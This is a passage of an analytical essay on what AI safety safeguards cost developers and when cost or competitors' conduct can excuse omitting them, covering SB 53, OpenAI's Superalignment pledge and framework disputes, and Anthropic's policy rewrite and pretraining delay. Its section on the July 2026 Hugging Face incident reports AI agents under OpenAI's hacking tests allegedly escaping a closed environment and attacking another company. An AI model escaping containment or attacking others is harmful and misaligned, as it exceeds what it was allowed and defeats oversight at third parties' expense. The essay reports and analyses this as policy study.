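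Even careful estimates are incomplete. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares probes with language-model classifiers by counting the main arithmetic operations each needs. The researchers assume that every method can reuse 85% of its earlier input, and they warn that their results do not measure hardware use, delay or money. This comparison is a fair guide to which method is cheaper, but a court that had to calculate the burden of a precaution would need the developer's actual bills.

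### Paperwork and testing

Much of what SB 53 requires is paperwork, such as a published framework and incident reports. Government estimates of the burden from similar rules are low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed under President Biden for developers of very powerful models. The department expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

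Industry groups said this was far too low, and the head of a payments company suggested compliance could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours of compliance work in the first year. ChatGPT gave 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

The disagreement hardly matters for a large developer. Even at 1,140 hours and $395 an hour, the highest rate Rinehart mentions, the work would cost about $450,000. That is less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's full duties begin. The payments executive's highest figure would be about 0.16% of that revenue.

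Smaller firms have more reason to worry about these costs. California's economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour, for a total of $6,768. Rinehart points out that a small business may have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the total to $17,760.

Official estimates are unreliable in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often rely on an analyst's judgement, and rarely check the estimate once companies start filling in the forms.

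Rinehart thinks the chatbots' answers suggest that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots had no records of what any company had spent, and some of ChatGPT's first-year estimates were below the official ones. The chatbots' answers for the same rule also differed by a factor of four.

A more serious problem is that paperwork estimates leave out most of the work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* distinguishes administrative costs, such as writing a report, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Reporting that a model passed a test for biological weapons knowledge takes a few hours, but running the test may take experts several weeks. A developer can reasonably count the experts' time as part of its burden, unless it was going to run the test anyway.

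### Staff and security

Developers have said much less about staff costs. The second classifier paper has 29 authors, all from Anthropic, though some probably spent only part of their time on it. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack the first prototype and paid them $95,000 in total. By its best estimate they spent 4,720 hours, which works out to about $20 an hour. The total is tiny for a large developer, but it excludes the cost of the staff who designed the tests and graded the results.

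Staff can be a constraint even for a rich company, because few people have the right skills and training more takes time. Karnofsky's complaint about Anthropic's old framework was largely that it drew security staff away from more useful work. An outsider would find this burden much harder to check than a computing bill. The company would have to show what else those people were doing and why it could not hire more.

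Protecting model files from theft also requires guards, locked rooms and special hardware, so it won't become cheap as quickly as software did. RAND said that nobody yet knows how to protect against the most capable state hackers. A developer that cites this as an excuse is claiming that it can't comply, rather than that complying costs too much.

### Rules that wait for AI to do the work

AI itself may make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will be able to test other models for dangerous abilities, attack them to find weaknesses, watch for security incidents, file reports and answer regulators' questions. But an AI agent can't stand guard at a data centre, and some tests need human participants. Automation also wouldn't shorten the wait if a law made developers hold a model for six months before releasing it.

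The paper proposes that some rules include an "automatability trigger", which would delay their effect until AI could do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Its example is a law against exporting, without permission, a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that could identify such models. The test could wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models outside the law and miss no more than 1% of those it covers. It would also have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every company on fair terms.

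Once such a law was in force, a developer could hardly use the cost of the test as an excuse, because lawmakers would already have set the highest acceptable cost. Before then, it would need no excuse because it would have no duty under that law, although it could still be liable for negligence. The trigger is therefore a way to write the first view into a statute, by making cost a condition for the duty to exist.

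The main risk, as the paper acknowledges, is that dangerous models arrive before the cheap test does. If a reliable test already existed but cost $200,000, a developer with $500 million in revenue could easily afford it, yet the trigger would not require the developer to use it. Supporters of the fourth view would object that strangers should not have to wait for protection until it becomes cheap. A trigger seems easier to defend if it applies only to small firms.

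According to the paper, a trigger should also speed up development of the test, since companies would know that a market was coming. But the developers best able to build the test may be the ones the law would bind, and they would gain from delay. The paper also suggests public subsidies and advance commitments to buy compliance tools. These could fund independent firms that have no reason to delay.

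Officials would also have to decide when compliance had become cheap enough. They have estimated paperwork burdens poorly in the past, so they might make this decision years too early or too late. The paper's example avoids the worst of this problem because a fixed price for a single test is easier to verify than the total cost of complying with a law.

### The Superalignment pledge

The best-known complaint about a broken safety promise concerns OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had already secured, so the amount did not grow as the company acquired more chips. The pledge should have become easier to fulfill each year.

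Kahn's sources explained how the Superalignment team ended up with much less. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and gave the team a small allocation. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the team lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

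Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources agreed that the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 in the week Leike resigned.

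The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have had grievances. But there were about six of them, their accounts largely agreed, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later said that the pledge covered safety work across the whole company, thereby denying that there was a shortfall and not offering cost as an excuse for one.

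Cost would have been a weak excuse even if OpenAI had offered it. A fifth of a company's compute is a heavy burden, but OpenAI chose the figure itself and knew how much compute it had.

Outsiders still can't check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise, because they don't know how much compute it had secured by July 2023, which projects it counts as safety research, or how much compute those projects have used. In any case, the four years do not end until July 2027.

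### Disputes over OpenAI's frameworks

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have had them in place before release.

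OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. OpenAI was therefore disputing whether the duty applied, based on what the model could do rather than what the safeguards cost.

Outsiders could check part of this answer by reading the framework, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said its wording did not look ambiguous to him. The claim about autonomy was harder to check. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of how well models complete tasks independently. If so, OpenAI needed strong evidence to conclude that the new model was not autonomous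 enough.

California's Attorney General would not say whether the state was investigating. Without a ruling, it is unclear whether OpenAI breached any duty, and there is no sign that it left the safeguards out to save money.

The Midas Project later complained that OpenAI had released three models without publishing their risk tiers. Of these disputes, this one is the closest to a case of a missing report, and anyone can check whether the tiers are on OpenAI's website. If OpenAI had already done the tests, cost would be a poor explanation, because publishing four numbers for each model costs almost nothing. If it had not, the burden would be larger, but so would the shortfall. OpenAI again answered that it had complied with the law.

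### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of harm from an incomplete safeguard. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had told them to do so inside a closed environment. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, but includes them in its public products. It also says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

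These are allegations, but OpenAI has accepted some of the criticism. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's tests. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed a need for stronger monitoring during internal testing and better protection against hacking during evaluations.

The incident may not have breached SB 53. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. In the passages about safeguards, the state relies on what OpenAI knew and what it had told the public. The case could therefore test a legal duty that does not depend on how OpenAI worded its framework.

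Some officials are unsure whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. City & State PA (2026) quotes a letter to Altman in which a group of state attorneys general blame the company's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, goes further, saying the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). If he can prove this, OpenAI can't claim that it was unable to do better.

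OpenAI's later conduct gives Bonta some support. It extended its monitoring after the attack, so it could find the computing power once it decided that monitoring was important enough. OpenAI might reply that the delays were severe, which concerns the burden, and that nobody had known before July how necessary the monitoring was, which concerns what a reasonable company would have foreseen. A court applying the Hand formula would have to consider both.

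OpenAI has also asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). If California adopts the proposal, OpenAI will find it very hard to argue that such monitoring is too expensive.

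The attack also shows that others bear the burden when a developer omits a safeguard, since Hugging Face had to detect the intruders and shut them out. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Any figure for what OpenAI saved by monitoring less should therefore come with an estimate of what its victims and other companies had to spend.

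### How often developers plead cost

OpenAI did not publicly give cost as its reason in any of these four disputes. It denied falling short on the compute pledge, the Codex safeguards and the risk tiers. After the Hugging Face attack, it accepted that its safeguards needed to improve but did not claim that it could not have afforded better ones.

Anthropic came closest to using cost as an excuse when it rewrote its framework in February 2026, but it mainly argued that one company might be unable to provide some protections. It used this argument to change a commitment before its models reached the level at which those protections would have applied. Outsiders can check part of the claim against RAND's report on security, but they can't easily check how close Anthropic could have come to providing the protections with more money and staff.

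Four disputes involving a single company are a small and unusual sample. They became public because a watchdog, a journalist or a victim noticed something, and a developer that quietly screens only 70% of requests may never be noticed. Still, they suggest that cost arguments are more common in debates about what a law or framework should require than in responses to an accusation.

Developers have good reasons to avoid pleading cost even when the plea is true. A company that says a safeguard was too expensive comes close to admitting that it knew about the safeguard and left it out. SB 53 has no cost defence, so the admission would do little to help it. A company that shows the duty never applied, by contrast, escapes liability under that statute. Cost may therefore have influenced some of OpenAI's decisions even though the company never mentioned it. Kahn's sources and Bonta both say OpenAI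 put other goals first, which would be a matter of preference.

The best evidence would be the company's own records from before the dispute. They would show why managers refused a safety team's request for chips, and whether anyone looked for a cheaper safeguard or offered to delay a launch.

A state can demand such records, which journalists can see only if someone leaks them. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It was also monitoring other AI companies' compliance with California law. If the lawsuit goes to trial, the public may learn what OpenAI's managers thought better monitoring would cost and why they had not paid for it before July.

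## Whether competitors' conduct changes what a developer owes

A developer that pays for a safeguard may also fall behind rivals that skip it. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting its frontier safety framework in February 2026. The argument is that a safeguard is a greater burden when rivals do not use it, so a careful company should not have to promise as much when it acts alone.

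### Why a safeguard can cost more when rivals skip it

Suppose screening the last 30% of requests costs the hypothetical developer $6 million a year and prevents $15 million of expected harm. If its rivals don't screen, some customers may leave for a model that is slightly cheaper or never refuses them by mistake. If the developer loses $12 million in profit this way, its total burden is $18 million, more than the harm it prevents. But the rivals gain most of the business it loses, so the cost to society is still close to $6 million.

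Rivals can also make the safeguard less useful, because a blocked attacker may try another company's model. If 70% of attackers would switch and do just as much damage, screening the last 30% of requests would prevent $4.5 million of harm, which is less than the screening costs. On the first view, the developer would then have no duty to screen those requests.

This displacement argument applies only if a rival model is equally capable and easy to get, so it doesn't excuse a developer with a clear lead. It also applies only to misuse. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no rival's model would have attacked it instead, so better monitoring at OpenAI could have prevented the harm whatever other companies were doing.

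Anthropic's argument rests mainly on the influence a developer would lose by pausing alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others released poorly protected models, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

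Outsiders can't easily check this argument because it depends on several claims: that the paused company would fall far enough behind to matter, that its safety research depends on having the newest models, and that its rivals are worse at preventing disasters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that a company can still draw others towards better practices when it isn't leading, though less powerfully. Anthropic might therefore lose only a little influence from a short delay.

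### The old promise and its escape clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set capability levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards. If the company couldn't provide them in time, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

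This self-imposed duty always had an exception for competitors' conduct. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy gave the example of a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

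The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the reasoning behind the wider clause that Anthropic would add only a small risk in that situation. This reasoning is close to the displacement argument that protecting one model achieves less if another, unprotected model can already help someone build a weapon. If Anthropic used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to act.

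### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced this arrangement with two lists. One covers what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing on its own. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this division, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

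| Ability of the model | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers | A strong argument that users and thieves will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument, covering well-funded teams, probably with security against state hackers |
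| Automating AI research | Run ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish the findings | The same argument, covering leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The hypothetical developer's screening belongs mainly in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself. A developer with Anthropic's policy therefore couldn't use its rivals' conduct to excuse screening only 70% of requests. Competitors' conduct matters in the lower rows, where the safeguards cost more and may not be achievable.

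Anthropic also gave two reasons for the change that had less to do with rivals. The first was that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. The second was that governments had moved slowly.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's rewritten policy reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often, because uncertainty no longer keeps the stronger safeguards in place.

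The current policy limits how Anthropic can use the argument. Suppose the company decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its rivals would pose the risk anyway. It must then compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must both approve the report. Such disclosure is part of the remainder a developer owes on the second view, but the policy provides nothing for anyone the model harms.

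### Three promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy contains three promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. With a four-month lead, it could therefore spend at most about four months on extra safety work before the promise lapsed. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may seldom apply and is unlikely to last long when it does.

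Anthropic also promises to match its competitors, delaying if necessary, if all those that have or are close to having highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. The word "all" makes this promise hard to trigger. If there were five such competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of making a strong case, all five would do so only about a third of the time. A single reckless company would release Anthropic from the promise, even if the other four were more careful than Anthropic.

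Under the remaining promise, a duty exists only if the cost is acceptable, and the competitor's cost sets the limit. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost or effort. Suppose a competitor screens every request for $20 million a year. A developer that had made this promise would have to try to do the same if screening would cost it $22 million, but not if its older systems raised the cost to $40 million, even if screening would still prevent $50 million of harm.

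The developer would also need to know roughly what its rival spends, but companies publish few such figures. Anthropic adds that it will not necessarily delay a model to keep this promise, so it has promised only to try to have the safeguard before release.

None of this stops Anthropic from doing more. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

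### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause closer to Anthropic's old one. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition limits a race to the bottom, because if two companies both followed it, neither could use the other's low standard as a reason to go lower.

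The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework would make it much easier for a developer to cite its rivals' conduct as an excuse than OpenAI's clause would. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It does not promise to stay ahead of the least careful developer.

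If a large developer includes one of these clauses in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, it can rely on the clause without breaching that part of the statute. Anthropic addresses its SB 53 duties in separate documents. A court hearing a negligence claim would probably give such a clause little weight, since the tugboat owner in the 1932 case lost even though other owners also lacked receivers.

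### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something in return. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep.

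In return, Anthropic offered a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. The reports also cover some models that only its staff use. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had.

However, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments and other companies. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is too high but justifies releasing the model anyway, it will not cause the same alarm. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks since Anthropic's first one, and some may copy its weaker commitments but not its new reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

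They suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. These would be a fairly small burden even if no other company did the same. They also argue that a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation, which could solve it. If a developer cites its rivals' carelessness while lobbying against rules that would bind them, it is partly responsible for its own situation.

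### Broken promises

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before needing to rely on it. But he thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that it should face the consequences even if breaking them was right. He quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says Anthropic and its staff used the promises to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, disputes some of this but agrees that many employees, including himself, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, which he calls poor judgement.

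Mowshowitz also objects to the content of the change. Under the old clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only when a rival had crossed a danger threshold or was about to, so Anthropic would add little risk. He says Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, when it might add a lot of risk.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He said that if competitors all transparently did the right thing, Anthropic would do as well or better. Mowshowitz replied that "reality does not grade on a curve", so matching a careless rival does not make anyone safe. He expects Anthropic to do more than match careless rivals, but only because it will choose to.

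He also worries that other companies will be less willing to bear costs once Anthropic has endorsed the logic of a race. This could hinder the cooperation Anthropic wants. Conditional promises work only if rivals believe them, and a company that has already dropped one promise because of competition is harder to believe.

### Whether others' failures can shrink a duty

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy asks what people owe when others don't do their share. He treats beneficence, the duty to do good, as a project everyone shares. Suppose ending severe poverty would take $100 from each well-off person, but half of them give nothing. Murphy thinks the others do not have to give $200, because no one owes a greater sacrifice than they would if everyone complied. Critics object that if two people find two drowning children and one walks away, the other should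 save both.

If Murphy is right, a developer doesn't have to make up for what other companies fail to contribute. Suppose five companies should each pay $10 million towards a shared system for detecting engineered viruses, and two refuse. The other three would still owe $10 million each, but not the $16.7 million each needed to cover the shortfall, because Murphy's principle limits how much a person's share can grow and gives no reason to reduce it. If the system is useless without full funding, they could withdraw, but they would have to put the same money towards something else that does good.

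Most of a developer's safety duties are duties not to endanger people. Murphy's principle doesn't cover them, because it concerns beneficence and they aren't shares of a joint project. A driver owes pedestrians the same care even if every other driver ignores the speed limit. Similarly, the hypothetical developer owes strangers protection from its own model, so it may not screen that model less just because its rivals fail to screen theirs.

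However, other people's conduct can change which act is safest. A driver who keeps to 50 miles an hour on a motorway where everyone else is doing 80 may cause a crash. Anthropic similarly argues that the world could become less safe if it paused alone. If that is true, then on the second view it can justify going ahead, as long as the benefit to the public is large enough and Anthropic does whatever it still owes. But the company has to show that continuing reduces the danger, not just that its rivals behave badly.

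The displacement argument also looks weaker as a moral defence than one would expect from the arithmetic. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells poison to a murderer can't excuse himself by saying the shop next door would have sold it too. If two AI companies leave the same opening for an attacker, each can truthfully say closing its own would have changed nothing. If that excused them both, neither would be responsible for an attack they could have prevented together.

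### When every company gives the same reason

If every developer uses its rivals' carelessness as a reason to be less careful, each helps make that reason true for the others. The effect depends on where they start, even when the costs and dangers are the same. If two developers begin with strong safeguards and each lowers them only if the other does, neither moves first and both stay careful. If they begin with weak safeguards and each strengthens them only after seeing strong evidence that the other has, again neither moves first, but both stay careless and each can truthfully blame the other.

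The first rule is fragile because a third developer with weak safeguards would release both of the others. Anthropic's current policy is better than the second rule, since it includes some unconditional plans and a promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead. But for the most expensive safeguards, the current policy is closer to the second rule than the old policy was.

A company can also speed up the race it complains about. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, although he says it also gives Anthropic more power to draw others towards good practices, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then encouraging others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best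 current safety practices are woefully inadequate. Anthropic therefore can't treat all the pressure from its rivals as something it had no part in creating.

The Race to the Top also complicates the claim that safeguards cost more when rivals skip them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. If he is right, a company can gain staff because its rivals skip a safeguard, and it should subtract that benefit from the safeguard's cost.

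The term "collective-action problem" may also suggest that companies want a solution more than they do. Fishermen who overfish destroy their own livelihoods, so they would all gain from an enforced limit. If AI companies all skip screening, each saves money and strangers bear most of the risk. Unless the companies care about those strangers or fear that a disaster would hurt the companies too, they have little reason to agree to screen, and a government may have to require it.

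Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, does not see the race as a coordination problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues against the long unilateral pause that the old policy might have required, because people would probably see it as crying wolf while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous. He still thinks a unilateral pause could one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

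### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026, Anthropic did slow down alone, though by much less than Karnofsky had feared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies had to improve AI more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved its alignment work and the security of its model files.

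*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. Reassigning them may be a larger burden than the delay itself.

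Investors do not seem to have thought that pausing the release would ruin Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had also slowed its research after the Hugging Face attack, so Anthropic was not the only company holding back.

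The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a median estimate of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. If Anthropic led by three months, losing three days would shrink its lead by about 3%, while losing six weeks would shrink it by almost half. The model does not directly measure Anthropic's competitive position, but it suggests that the company may have given up much less than six weeks of progress.

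By the same estimate, the delay gives the rest of the world only a few extra days to prepare. But Anthropic mainly wanted the time to improve its own security and alignment, and that work could be valuable even if the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic lost little by the delay, which is then weak evidence of how much a developer loses by acting alone. Another commenter replies that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. A six-week delay to one stage of one model's training probably doesn't meet that standard.

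Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland estimates that if the company continued this practice, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

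Anthropic will now find it harder to argue that every unilateral delay is too burdensome. Lifland thinks a company can bear a delay of a few weeks on its own, but that this would not make AI safe. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

### OpenAI's proposal and the statement against Anthropic

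On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed a way for companies to share the burden of waiting. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If every serious competitor agreed and complied, a careful company would no longer lose its lead by waiting, and none could use the race as an excuse. Until then, OpenAI gives up almost nothing by making the proposal.

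The agreement would need a reliable way to tell when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If a rival could appear to stay within the limit while building a stronger model, a company that obeyed it honestly would again be holding back alone.

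A company can also draw public criticism for refusing to act alone. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after the statement, but may have decided on it earlier, and Amodei did not give criticism as the reason.

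Signing a statement is easy, and the number of signatures is not evidence that Anthropic lost any staff or customers. But a developer that counts the influence it would lose by falling behind should also count the influence it loses when people stop trusting it.
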